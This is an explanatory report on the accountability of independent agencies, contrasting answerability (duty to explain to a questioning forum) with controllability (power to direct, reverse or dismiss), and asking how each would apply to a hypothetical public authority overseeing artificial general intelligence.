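# Answerability and controllability: two forms of accountability for independent agencies, and what they would mean for an AGI authority

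## Independent agencies and the question of who holds them to account

An independent agency is a public body that a legislature creates by law. Its leaders make decisions without taking orders from elected politicians, but they must stay within a mandate, which is the set of goals and powers that the law gives the agency. For example, a legislature tells a central bank to keep prices stable, and the bank decides what interest rate will achieve that. Many countries run competition authorities, securities regulators and energy regulators in the same way.

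Americans also use "independent" more loosely, for any government body outside a department, which causes some confusion. The Congressional Research Service noted this in *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023), a study for the US Congress. In this looser sense, the word covers the Small Business Administration, which generally follows the President's policies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is inside the Department of Energy but has considerable freedom from presidential direction. Here, an agency is independent if it has that freedom, whether or not it is part of a department.

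The American model dates from 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. The commission was at first part of the Department of the Interior, whose secretary had to approve many of its administrative matters, and it had little power until the Hepburn Act of 1906. Congress then used it as a pattern for the Federal Reserve (1913), the Federal Trade Commission (1914), the Securities and Exchange Commission (1934) and many others.

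### How power reaches an agency

In the standard view of parliamentary democracy, authority passes down a chain. Voters choose legislators, ministers draw their powers from parliament, statutes limit how much administrators may decide, and courts enforce those limits. Each level has some control over the one below it. Voters can vote out a legislature, a parliament can remove a minister, and a minister can instruct an official.

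Independent agencies are more loosely connected to this chain. In *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, the political scientists Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002) defined delegation as a formal decision in public law that moves policymaking authority from elected bodies, or bodies that elected politicians manage, to a non-majoritarian institution. Such an institution has some specialised public authority of its own, but voters do not directly elect it and elected officials do not directly manage it. The category includes central banks, specialised courts, standard-setting boards and the European Commission, as well as regulators.

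Political scientists usually analyse the arrangement in terms borrowed from economics. The politicians who delegate power are the "principals", and the body that receives it is their "agent". Over time, an agent develops interests of its own, which may simply be a sincere view of the best policy, and these can differ from what the principals want. The "agency loss" is the difference between the policies the principals would have preferred and those the agent produces. Principals can reduce it beforehand by granting narrow powers, or afterwards by monitoring the agent and overruling it. Either remedy also reduces the benefit of delegating, because the point was to let somebody else decide.

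Thatcher and Stone Sweet define an agent's independence by its "zone of discretion", which is the sum of the powers its principals have delegated to it, minus the sum of the instruments they can use to constrain or annul its actions. Nobody can put numbers on these sums, but the formula shows why a list of an agency's powers is a poor guide to its independence. A licensing office inside a ministry and an independent licensing commission might hold identical powers over companies, but the commission has the wider zone because no minister can reverse its decisions by issuing an order.

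The terms "principal" and "agent" fit poorly when a body's zone of discretion is almost unlimited. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone proposed calling such a body a trustee, which can end up governing the people who created it. The European Court of Justice is a trustee when it interprets the founding treaties, because its rulings bind the member states that set it up. When it interprets an ordinary EU regulation, it is an agent, because the EU's legislators can respond by amending the regulation.

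### Why legislatures insulate agencies

Insulation means the legal and practical protections that keep elected politicians from directing an agency. Politicians often vote for these protections precisely to limit their own power. A government that promises low inflation has a motive to break its word shortly before an election, when cheap credit is popular. Firms and unions that foresee this will raise prices and wages early, causing inflation before the government has broken its promise. The promise is easier to believe if next year's politicians cannot instruct the central bank. The same reasoning applies to other policies whose benefits arrive after the next election. Thatcher and Stone Sweet concluded from this reasoning that the more firmly politicians want to bind their successors, the more power they will hand over and the weaker the controls they will keep. Politicians who face an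 uncertain field and expect to change course as they learn will want strong controls.

Defenders of agencies most readily cite expertise. Legislators cannot follow every technical question in banking or drug safety, so they set general terms and leave specialists to apply them as problems come up. Expertise alone is a weaker argument for insulation than it looks, because a ministry can hire specialists too. Insulation lets those specialists reach an unwelcome conclusion and keep their posts. Not everyone accepts the picture of the neutral expert. Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court wrote that it soon came to look "a bit 'quaint'", in a passage quoted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*.

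Some powers are also dangerous in the hands of whoever holds office. A body that can investigate a company, fine it or refuse it a licence can also punish the government's critics and reward its friends. According to the Congressional Research Service, one rationale for independence was that agencies make binding rules and judge individual cases, which resembles the work of legislatures and courts and should therefore be free from executive direction. Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member whom President Trump dismissed, said in an interview in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) that independence lets boards decide "on the merits, about the facts".

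Thatcher and Stone Sweet's list includes a less flattering reason as well. Politicians delegate so that somebody else takes the blame for unpopular policies.

### The instruments of insulation

A handful of legal devices do most of the work.

- Fixed terms let a member serve a set number of years whatever happens at the next election, and staggering makes the terms end at different times, so that a new government cannot replace the whole leadership at once.
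- For-cause removal means that an official may lose the post only for stated reasons, in US statutes usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and never for a disagreement over policy.
- Multi-member boards spread each decision over several people, and many American statutes limit how many of them may come from one party.
- Separate funding, from fees or other revenue, takes away the legislature's yearly opportunity to punish an agency through its budget.

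The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, shows how the devices combine. Under the design described in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the President appoints five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. About three of the five seats come open every four years, so a one-term President would fill a majority just as terms expire. The design therefore delays and softens a change of direction but does not prevent it. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve fourteen-year terms, so a one-term President would fill only two seats as terms expire.

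Few agencies have all of these features. The Congressional Research Service found that the law requires a party balance on the boards of all the multi-member federal financial regulators except the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, however, while the Securities and Exchange Commission has to ask Congress for its money. Protection against removal without cause also varies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counted 33 multi-member bodies in the executive branch with at least one full-time, Senate-confirmed member, and only 16 had a for-cause removal clause in their statutes. Most of these clauses are now legally doubtful, because the Supreme Court struck down the Federal Trade Commission's in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

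### The democratic objection

The democratic objection to independent agencies is that people whom no voter chose, and whom no elected official can dismiss, make decisions that bind everyone. It applies even when the agencies decide well. Citizens who dislike a tax can vote against the party that raised it, but if they dislike an interest rate or the approval of a merger, nobody on the ballot made the decision and perhaps nobody on it could have stopped it. American commissions were long a clear example. They write rules with the force of law and then investigate and punish those who break them, and for over a century they did so outside what The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) calls "the ordinary chain of presidential accountability". *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that for the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the President may now dismiss at will,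 and probably for most of the other commissions.

One answer is the legislature, which wrote the agency's mandate and can rewrite it or abolish the agency. Elected politicians do sometimes take power back, which political scientists call "de-delegation". HKU Law's *Alec Stone Sweet et al on Reversing Delegation* (2023) summarises a journal issue on the subject. But rewriting a statute is slow and blunt, and the power to abolish an agency is of little use to someone who objects to one decision. In the United States, a President can also veto the change, and Gorsuch doubted that any President would willingly sign away regulatory power that he controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

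Defenders also point out that insulated agencies explain themselves a great deal. The US financial regulators send Congress periodic reports, and their officials testify when asked. Government auditors examine the agencies, and courts can review their actions. This is answerability, the duty to inform an outside body, give it reasons and respond to its questions. Controllability is the degree to which someone else can direct an agency, reverse its decisions or remove its leaders. Independent agencies have a good deal of answerability and, by design, little controllability. People have long disputed whether explanation can make up for the missing control. The Congressional Research Service took no side, but warned that insulation from politicians may leave the regulated industry with more influence over an agency.

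### An AGI authority

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Suppose a government created an AGI authority, a public body with power over such systems. No such authority exists, but politicians have proposed versions of each task it might perform.

An AGI authority might test frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, for dangerous abilities and report what it finds. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process of this kind. An evaluator would not compel anyone to do anything, but it could do much harm by mistakenly declaring a dangerous model safe.

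An AGI authority might license models, so that a company would need permission to train or release one. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would require federal approval before an advanced system could go into use (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The House version would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A licensing body binds private parties directly, as a securities or nuclear regulator does.

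The authority might instead run a state project that builds the systems itself. This idea has had some support in Washington since a congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 (War on the Rocks, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The authority would then control the dangerous capability itself, and there would be no regulated company with an interest in challenging it.

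The usual reasons for insulation apply to all of these tasks, though not equally. An evaluator needs insulation mainly so that it can publish bad news about a model the government favours. For a licensing body, the need for credible commitment is a strong reason, since a promise to hold back an unsafe model will be hardest to keep when a rival country or company is about to release one. The fear of partisan use is strongest for a state project, but so is the democratic objection, because the more dangerous the power, the worse it seems to leave it with people nobody can dismiss. On Thatcher and Stone Sweet's reasoning about design, the wish to bind future governments is a reason for weak controls over the authority, but deep uncertainty about the technology is a reason for strong ones.

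In late 2026, a new Congress is preparing AI legislation. Most of the proposals that assign emergency powers give them to a cabinet secretary, though Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has called for an independent AI safety agency. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing and relies for now on a voluntary accord with the companies, and the accord's independent oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026).

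A central bank can publish its reasons and correct a wrong interest rate at its next meeting. An AGI authority might have to keep its evidence secret, because describing what a model can do may help someone misuse it. It might have days or hours to decide, and nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. Would a duty to explain and justify its conduct be enough to hold the authority to account, or would someone also need the power to direct it, reverse its decisions and dismiss its leaders?

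## Accountability as a relationship between an actor, a forum and consequences

Whether a duty to explain would be enough to hold an AGI authority to account depends on what accountability is, and people use the word for many things. Koppell (2005) noted in *Pathologies of Accountability* that President George W. Bush wanted to hold both elementary schools and countries that support terrorism accountable. The word began in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I ordered the property holders of England to count their possessions, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. Rulers now account to their subjects instead.

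Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

### The parts of the definition

Suppose an inspector from an independent food safety agency visits a dairy in March and passes it. In May, cheese from the dairy makes forty people seriously ill, and it turns out the pasteuriser had been running too cool since the winter. A parliamentary committee calls in the head of the agency.

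The head is the actor, and the committee is the forum. An actor can also be a whole organisation, and a forum can be a court, an audit office or a single journalist. Bovens's definition covers more than principals and their agents, because the forum need not have given the actor its powers. A court, for example, delegated nothing to the food agency, but the agency still has to answer to it.

The head must also be obliged to appear. Here the obligation is legal, but it can be informal, as when officials feel bound to hold a press conference after an accident.

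Bovens and his colleagues at Utrecht University divide what happens next into three stages: information, debate and consequences. First the head tells the committee what the agency did and, because something went wrong, why. She says the agency halved the length of its visits two years ago to reach more dairies, so the inspector relied on the dairy's own temperature log. In the debate, members ask whether anyone warned her about the shorter visits and how many other dairies passed in the same way. They may question her facts or reasons, and she has to respond. The committee then reaches a judgement, perhaps that halving the visits was reckless, and consequences may follow.

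Those consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, faced court proceedings, but Bovens also counts the damage the publicity did to her career as a consequence. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Auditors usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but parliament can take up their findings and press a minister to act. The committee in the example cannot dismiss the head of the agency, who has a fixed term, though a damning report may prevent her from getting a second one.

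Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanction", which he found too legal and too negative, since forums also praise actors. Here "sanction" has a wide meaning that includes loss of reputation. A sanction only has to be possible, and most account-giving ends without one. Scholars disagree about whether a relationship with no possible sanction still counts as accountability.

Removing the parts one at a time shows what each of them contributes.

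| Part removed | What happens in the dairy case | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agency, its regional office and the ministry each say that another of them set the length of visits | A failure that nobody answers for |
| Forum | The head posts an explanation online for anyone who happens to read it | Publicity |
| Obligation | The head attends because it suits her, and could have stayed away | A favour |
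| Explanation and justification | The head hands over the visit records but gives no reasons | Data |
| Conduct | Members ask how pasteurisers work, and never what the agency did | Expert advice |
| Questions | The head reads out a statement and leaves | A speech |
| Judgement | Members hear her out and come to no view | A briefing |
| Possible consequences | The committee condemns the shorter visits, but the head's post, budget and reputation are all safe | A complaint |

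### To whom, by whom, about what and why

Bovens classifies accountability relationships using four questions, the first of which is to whom the actor gives an account. A parliamentary committee is a political forum, as are voters, parties and, informally, the media. In a parliamentary system, political accountability usually runs back up the chain of delegation to the voters, but the head of an independent agency may answer directly to parliament instead of through a minister. Four other kinds of forum could examine the same failed inspection.

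- **Legal.** If the victims sued, a court would measure the agency's conduct against statutes and precedents. Bovens considers this the least ambiguous kind of accountability because the standards are so detailed.
- **Administrative.** Auditors, ombudsmen and inspectors general examine whether an agency spends its money lawfully and, increasingly, whether it spends it well. An auditor might ask if the shorter visits were a false economy.
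- **Professional.** A veterinary association could ask whether the inspector had followed its code of practice, and discipline him if he had not.
- **Social.** Consumer groups, charities and the public at large may expect an explanation too, although the agency often has no formal duty to give them one.

Bovens left open whether social accountability is accountability in the full sense, because these groups often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. For example, school inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published their reports online. Bovens saw little evidence that many parents acted on the full reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to explain themselves in public.

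Each forum applies its own standards, so the food agency could win in court and still get a poor report from the auditor. Bovens calls this the "problem of many eyes".

Bovens's second question, who gives the account, raises the opposite difficulty, the "problem of many hands". One manager may have proposed the shorter visits, a board may have approved them and someone else may have drawn up the schedule, and some of these people may have left by the time anyone falls ill. A forum can avoid this problem by treating the agency as a single corporate actor, as courts often do. It can also call the head to answer for everyone below her, as is usual in politics. A third option is to hold every member responsible for the whole, but Bovens thinks this is fair only in special cases, such as a small cabinet, because it treats a director who orders a fraud the same as a statistician who merely processes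 the figures. Judging each person by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do, is fairer, but somebody has to find out who did what.

An actor may have to account for money, procedure or results, and can do well on one but badly on another. For example, an inspector may complete every step on his form and still miss a faulty pasteuriser.

The last question is why the actor gives an account. Accountability is "vertical" when the forum has formal power over the actor, as a minister has over a department. It is "horizontal" when the forum has no such power and the actor feels only a moral duty to give an account, as is usual with consumer groups. Auditors and ombudsmen can rarely force an agency to do anything, but they report to a minister or parliament that can, which Bovens calls "diagonal" accountability. Because insulation weakens ministers' formal power over an agency, its accountability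 depends much more on its other forums.

### Three yardsticks

An accountability arrangement can meet every part of the definition and still work badly. Bovens proposes three criteria for judging it, one for each of three purposes that accountability might serve.

The democratic standard for judging an accountability arrangement is popular control, meaning how far the arrangement lets elected bodies monitor an agency, evaluate what it does and induce it to change course in line with their preferences. Elected bodies can monitor an independent agency well, but its insulation makes it harder for them to change its course. A low score for popular control may therefore reflect only the independence the agency was designed to have.

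The constitutional test of accountability is whether it prevents abuse. A forum needs enough investigative power to uncover corruption, and the possible sanctions must be severe enough to deter it. If the dairy had bribed the inspector, a committee that could only ask questions would probably never find out.

The learning yardstick is whether the arrangement gives officials feedback and a reason to improve. The head of the food agency might go back to longer visits, and other agencies that had read the committee's report might do the same without a hearing of their own.

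These yardsticks can conflict. A court that strikes down a law may prevent an abuse of power while overruling the people's elected representatives. Tight political control can turn an agency into what Bovens calls a "rule-obsessed" bureaucracy, which learns little. In 2007, he thought the arrangements for holding the European Union's agencies to account were better at preventing abuse than at providing democratic control. The Court of Justice, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office increasingly monitored the agencies, but the agencies' link to elected bodies was very indirect.

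*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) describes a study in which Bovens's colleague Thomas Schillemans applied the yardsticks to oversight boards for independent agencies in the Netherlands. The boards' relationship with agency directors met the definition of accountability. Directors felt obliged to inform the boards and answer their questions, and felt unable to ignore their judgement because the boards had links to the minister. The boards did best on learning, because they received all the major policy documents while they could still influence the decision, and they asked difficult questions that the directors took seriously. However, they provided few checks on abuse because members often come to share the agency's outlook, and for similar reasons they did little for parliamentary control.

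This result fits awkwardly with the rest of Bovens's theory. He describes accountability as an account given after the act, and classes earlier involvement as consultation or policymaking. He allows that the line is thin, since a parliamentary committee may require a minister to justify a position before an EU meeting and to change it if the committee is not convinced. But the Dutch boards were most useful when they heard the reasons before the act.

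### Accountability as a virtue

So far accountability has meant a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not. Bovens contrasts this with accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an official or organisation. This second use is especially common in the United States. The political scientist Melvin Dubnick surveyed bills proposed in Congress between 2001 and 2006 and found that 50 to 70 in each two-year term had "accountability" in the title, though most rarely used the word again. They included a Syria Accountability Act and an Accountability for Presidential Gifts Act.

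The head of the food agency has the virtue if she volunteers the whole truth about the shorter visits, even if no committee asks. If she evades every question at the hearing, the mechanism exists but she lacks the virtue. The virtue is much harder to measure because people disagree about its standards. In most European parliamentary systems, a good politician is responsive to the media, while a good civil servant avoids public appearances and is loyal to the minister.

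Two political scientists, Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer, argued about accountability in the 1930s and 1940s, though they called it "responsibility". Finer wanted a way to correct and punish officials, with dismissal as the last resort. Friedrich put more trust in officials' own sense of responsibility and in professional standards. Bovens considers the two positions complementary, because a forum needs standards to judge by, and standards have little effect if nobody can hold officials to them. But a legislature designing an agency can write only the mechanism for holding officials accountable into law. For example, it can require the agency's head to testify, but it can't guarantee that she will be candid.

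People also often mistake transparency and responsiveness for accountability. Transparency gives forums the information they need, but it does not ensure that any forum will examine it. Responsiveness means acting on what people want or need. If the food agency consulted shoppers before changing its inspections, it would be responsive, but it would not yet have justified its actions to anyone who could judge it. Some officials should not be responsive at all. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, gives the example of judges, who must apply the law regardless of what the politicians who appointed them prefer.

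### Koppell's list and Lindberg's narrower core

Koppell took the opposite approach to Bovens and spread the concept over five dimensions: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. In the dairy case, they come to roughly these questions:

- Transparency: did the agency reveal what it had done?
- Liability: did anyone face consequences for the failure?
- Controllability: did the agency do what its political masters wanted?
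- Responsibility: did it follow the law and its own rules?
- Responsiveness: did it meet the needs of the people who eat the cheese?

The answers can easily differ. If ministers had pressed for shorter visits and the agency had given way, it would have been controllable but served the public badly. Koppell drew up the list to describe such conflicts, which he thought could disable an organisation. He called this condition "multiple accountabilities disorder".

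The five thus include controllability but not answerability. The nearest item to answerability is transparency, since both require an agency to give out information. But an agency that publishes every inspection report and refuses all questions is transparent without being very answerable. An agency can also be answerable without being transparent to the public, if it answers a committee's questions fully behind closed doors. An AGI authority might have to work this way if its evidence is too dangerous to publish.

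Bovens objected that each of Koppell's dimensions is itself a vague umbrella term, and that no common scale exists for measuring them. Staffan Lindberg, also a political scientist, made a broader complaint about the whole literature, in which he had counted well over 100 types and uses of accountability, but his argument applies to Koppell's list too. When scholars meet something that lacks a defining feature of accountability, he argued, they tend to loosen the definition until it fits. He called this "conceptual stretching", a term from the political theorist Giovanni Sartori. Sartori advised using a more general category instead. Someone who wants to compare apples with oranges should call them both fruit rather than redefine "apple". For Lindberg the general category is ways of limiting power, which also includes violence, economic pressure and public shaming. A researcher who called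 all of these accountability might find that violence does nothing for public services and wrongly conclude that accountability does nothing for them.

Lindberg's own core has five conditions. An agent gives an account, the account covers an area of conduct, and a principal receives it. The principal has the right to demand information and justification, and the right to sanction the agent for failing to provide them. On this view, the committee must be able to punish the head of the food agency for refusing to explain herself, but it need not be able to punish her for the failed inspection. Ombudsmen, for example, can typically go to court if an office withholds information, but they cannot penalise the decision they are investigating.

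In a later article, *Mapping accountability*, Lindberg (2013) accused Bovens and the "Utrecht School" of "reinventing the wheel" with their actors and forums. The two definitions overlap a good deal, but "forum" and "principal" do not mean the same thing. Lindberg's timeline starts with a principal transferring power to an agent. That describes a parliament and the agency it created, but not an ombudsman, whom he also counts as a principal.

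Both scholars distinguish accountability from control. Bovens regards it as one form of control among several, since orders, budgets and laws can direct an agency without requiring anyone to explain themselves. Lindberg adds that only an actor with discretion can owe an account, because an actor without it has no decisions of its own to justify. If a minister had ordered the agency to halve its visits, and the law had required the agency to obey, the committee should have questioned the minister instead.

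## How answerability differs from controllability

In the dairy case, the head of the food agency was answerable to the parliamentary committee, which could question her for as long as it liked. But the committee did not control her, because it could neither dismiss her nor order her to bring back the longer visits.

Writers on agencies often treat answerability and controllability as the same thing. In *Accountability, Control and Independence*, Busuioc blamed this for a supposed dilemma about the European Union's agencies. Critics wanted the agencies to be both independent and accountable, but they assumed that somebody must control an accountable agency, and concluded that more independence must mean less accountability. Busuioc replied that independence conflicts with control, but that an independent agency can still be required to explain itself afterwards. She classes accountability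 as "ex post control", so she uses "control" more broadly than this report uses "controllability".

### A test for new cases

An agency is answerable if it must give reasons for its conduct to a forum entitled to question them. An agency that publishes statements only when it chooses is not answerable, and neither is one that files an annual report nobody may question.

For classifying agencies, the forum must also be outside the chain of command. Bovens allows an official's superior to be a forum, which makes sense in everyday management, but a superior who hears how his own order turned out is partly judging himself. Reporting only to the person who gives the orders therefore does not count as answerability here.

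An agency is controllable to the degree that somebody else can change what it does or who leads it. That depends on who they are, what they would have to do, how long it would take and how many others would have to agree. A minister who can issue an instruction this afternoon has far more control than a parliament that would need to pass a statute.

An executive order that President Reagan signed in 1981 illustrates the difference between answerability and control. According to Ahmed, Menand and Rosenblum (2023), Reagan's lawyers claimed that the Constitution let the President not only request information from agencies, which is part of answerability, but also stop them from issuing rules until the White House had signed off, which is control.

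Penalties can support either answerability or controllability. Punishing a witness who refuses to answer enforces answerability without changing the agency's decision. Courts have limited control over an agency. A judge who strikes down a rule because the agency exceeded its mandate changes what the agency does, but usually cannot tell it which policy to adopt instead.

### The levers of control

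Most control over an independent agency comes through six mechanisms, listed here from strongest to weakest by how reliably one person or body can use them to change a particular decision.

An order is the strongest form of control because it settles the matter before the agency decides. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) noted that the regulators of Britain's privatised utilities depended heavily on ministers' prior decisions about which principles to apply. He repeated a warning that ministers could use such powers to pressure regulators behind the scenes.

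Reversal, which comes next, lets a politician undo a single decision, though the agency still chooses what to decide in the first place. In Germany, the Minister of Economics could authorise a merger that the Federal Cartel Office, the competition authority, had refused, and did so for Daimler-Benz and the aerospace company MBB.

Dismissing an official does not reverse her decision, and her successor may agree with it. The threat of dismissal is usually more effective than dismissal itself, because an official who could lose her post at any time may treat a request as an order. An unlimited power to dismiss officials can therefore come close to a power to command them.

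Politicians who try to control an agency through appointments have to wait for a vacancy, and the person they choose may disappoint them. They may also not exploit the power to appoint. In *The third force*, Thatcher studied regulators in four European countries between 1990 and 2001 and found that elected politicians had not used their powers to appoint party politicians.

A budget affects everything an agency does, which makes it a poor tool for correcting one decision. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe pointed out that if Congress thinks an agency is enforcing a law too weakly, cutting the agency's budget will only make enforcement weaker.

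Amending the mandate can change an agency more deeply than any other lever, and can even abolish it. It comes last because it is slow and requires many people to agree.

This order can change with circumstances. Busuioc interviewed directors and management board members at several EU agencies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually has a single vote on an agency's board but often provides most of the money. One board member said the Commission would let a board decide as it wished, then ask how it planned to proceed without funds. In another interview, Busuioc heard that the Commission had a veto in practice. One powerful agency adopted its work programme only provisionally while it waited for the Commission's opinion, then rewrote the programme to match that opinion without a new vote. Busuioc's interviews were provisional and her interviewees anonymous, and she claimed only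 that this happens in some agencies. Still, the interviews show that someone who classifies an agency by its statute alone may misclassify it.

### Four combinations

Either property can exist without the other.

| | Answerable | Not answerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | The US Environmental Protection Agency. The President can dismiss its head. It must publish reasons for its rules, and Congress can question its officials. | President Nixon's Special Investigations Unit, the "Plumbers". It worked in secret for the White House and explained itself to nobody else. |
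| **Not controllable, or barely** | The European Central Bank. No government may give it orders. It reports every year to the European Parliament, whose committees can question its president. | An American criminal jury that acquits. It gives no reasons, and no judge can overturn the acquittal or punish the jurors for it. |

Nixon's White House set up the Plumbers in 1971 to stop leaks to the press, and members of the unit burgled the office of a psychiatrist who had treated the leaker of the Pentagon Papers. The unit was fully controllable, but it wasn't answerable to Congress or the courts because neither knew there was anything to ask about. A state project to build AGI could end up in the same position if a president ran it on secret orders.

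Busuioc mentioned this combination only in a footnote and left it out of her main scenarios because, she reasoned, an agency under close control has little discretion to account for. That is reasonable if the controller answers to someone for the orders, as a minister does to parliament. Otherwise, the controller has the discretion and does not have to account for it.

A jury is neither answerable nor controllable, but this need not be a problem, because it decides one case and then disbands. An agency that decided thousands of cases with neither form of accountability would be much more worrying, and Busuioc regards this combination as the truly problematic one for agencies.

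*Trump v. Slaughter* made the Federal Trade Commission much more controllable without changing its answerability. The President can now dismiss its members at will, but the commission has the same duty to give reasons and testify as before. In these two respects, it used to resemble the European Central Bank and now belongs in the same category as the Environmental Protection Agency.

Agencies that politicians control less can be more answerable for their decisions. When Majone compared Europe with the United States in 1998, he found that American agencies were more independent and also faced stricter demands for written reasons, public hearings and review by the courts. The French competition authority could not open an investigation without the government, and in Spain a minister could approve a merger without even informing the competition tribunal. British regulators were technically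 accountable to Parliament but had little structured supervision, and English law gave them an incentive not to state their reasons, since this made their decisions harder for a court to review. Majone relied on examples rather than measurements, and the laws have changed since, but a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the idea that answerability must fall when political control does.

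### Two hard cases

Even when nobody can dismiss a board's members over policy, a simple majority in parliament may be able to amend its founding law. Majone's example is Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, before the euro. No minister could instruct it, but its independence rested on an ordinary statute of 1957. Majone concluded that even such an independent bank had to follow a policy broadly acceptable to elected politicians in the long run.

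In 1990, Chancellor Helmut Kohl pushed through immediate monetary union with East Germany over the vocal opposition of the Bundesbank's president, Karl-Otto Pöhl. The Bundesbank then raised interest rates to levels that caused serious trouble for the German government and neighbouring countries. Politicians had got their way on the larger decision, but they did not control what the bank did next. A board like this has low controllability from month to month, but rather more over a decade.

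How easily a government can control an agency also depends on the size of the majority needed to change the agency's legal status. With minor exceptions, the European Central Bank's status can change only if every member state agrees to amend a treaty, so a single government can block the change. A statute is less secure where the government has a parliamentary majority, because a minister can plausibly threaten to amend it, and the threat alone may be enough to influence the agency.

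The opposite difficulty arises with an official whom a minister can dismiss at any moment, but whose work nobody sees. She is highly controllable by the formal test, but in practice the minister cannot tell when to dismiss her. She may be doing excellent work or none at all, and he will learn which only if something goes wrong in public. She is still controllable, because he could act at once if he found out, but she is not answerable. The same was true of the Plumbers, except that here even the person in charge does not know what the official is doing.

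### How the two affect each other

A minister with no information might do harm even if he used his power conscientiously. Gersen and Stephenson (2023), in *Over-Accountability*, describe situations in which a rational but poorly informed principal rewards bad actions instead of good ones. By accountability they mean roughly the power to reward and punish, so their argument bears on what this section calls control. For example, one head of a counter-terrorism unit might quietly prevent an attack, while another stages a dramatic raid on a harmless group. If the minister sees only the raid, he may well promote the second, and ambitious officials in the unit will learn that dramatic raids earn promotion. If he had no power to promote or dismiss, he would at least not have made things worse.

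More reporting helps only if the minister can understand the reports. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) points out that the agents often have the expertise. They may then have more influence over an organisation's goals than the people nominally in charge. The minister needs someone who can ask good follow-up questions, which is why a right to question is more useful than a right to receive documents.

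Information can also go unused. Papadopoulos, in *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance*, observes that voters can punish politicians but are often badly informed, while journalists are well informed but have no formal power to punish. Each makes up for what the other lacks when a newspaper story prompts voters or a parliamentary committee to act. The same division of labour could work for overseeing an agency. A forum that only asks questions is useful if someone with power over the agency is listening, and may be close to useless otherwise. Papadopoulos also warns that a body with strong formal oversight powers can be a "paper tiger" if it lacks the time, expertise or will to use them.

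The most troublesome interaction between the two is when one person's control over an agency interferes with the account it owes to someone else. An agency head whom the president can fire at will still has to testify to Congress, but she has a reason to leave out whatever would embarrass the president. A president who fires an inspector general, an agency's internal investigator, may cut off reports that Congress also relied on.

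Majone gives a British example of pressure that is hard to see from outside. The first head of the National Rivers Authority, which regulated water pollution, resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed the authority not to impose strict discharge limits on a textile firm near his constituency. A regulator that gave way to such pressure would presumably publish a technical reason for the lenient limits, and a committee could question that reason at length without learning the real one.

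### Control without a controller

So far, control has meant that some identifiable person or body has a specific means of influencing the agency. Moe and Majone thought this too narrow. In *Control and Feedback in Economic Regulation*, Moe (1985) examined how the National Labor Relations Board balanced the interests of American employers and unions, whose disputes it handles. Presidents, congressional committees, courts, the agency's own staff, its constituents and the state of the economy all significantly affected its decisions. Busuioc paraphrases the conclusion Moe drew in later work: "No one controls the agency, and yet the agency is under control."

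Majone turned the idea into advice for designing agencies. Older theories, he wrote, had looked for control at one fixed point, such as a minister's office. He saw it instead as the combined result of several choices:

- how much power to delegate
- whether to have one head or a board
- what procedures the agency must follow
- how politicians may overrule it
- where its money comes from
- who monitors it afterwards

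A court, a committee, budget limits or its own critics should check an agency that strays too far in any direction. Majone considered a duty to give reasons the simplest and most effective part of the design, because it makes the other parts work. When an agency explains a decision, a court can review its reasons, and the people affected know what to complain about.

Moe's findings are good evidence that no single body ran the Labor Board, but weaker evidence that the board was under control. Something can influence an agency's decisions without directing them, as a recession may. Several strong influences might also lead an agency to decisions that none of its overseers wanted. An article from the Cato Institute on the Federal Trade Commission shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether an agency is under control. Congressional hearings on regulatory agencies were rare and superficial,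 which might mean that Congress had lost control, or equally that the agencies were already giving committees what they wanted, so there was little to hold a hearing about.

The main objection to dispersed control is that it leaves nobody to blame. Lindberg quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that "Responsibility is null and void when nobody knows who is responsible." Mill wanted one person to receive all the praise or all the blame. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, made a related argument in the *Harvard Law Review*. She accepted that many bodies compete to control American agencies, but thought presidential control made the bureaucracy more transparent and more responsive to the public than other forms of control did.

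This objection is weaker than it looks when nobody has interfered with the agency. If no one could order the head of the food agency to shorten the visits, she made the decision and is to blame for it. The objection is much stronger when several overseers have each influenced the agency in private, because she and the overseers can then blame one another.

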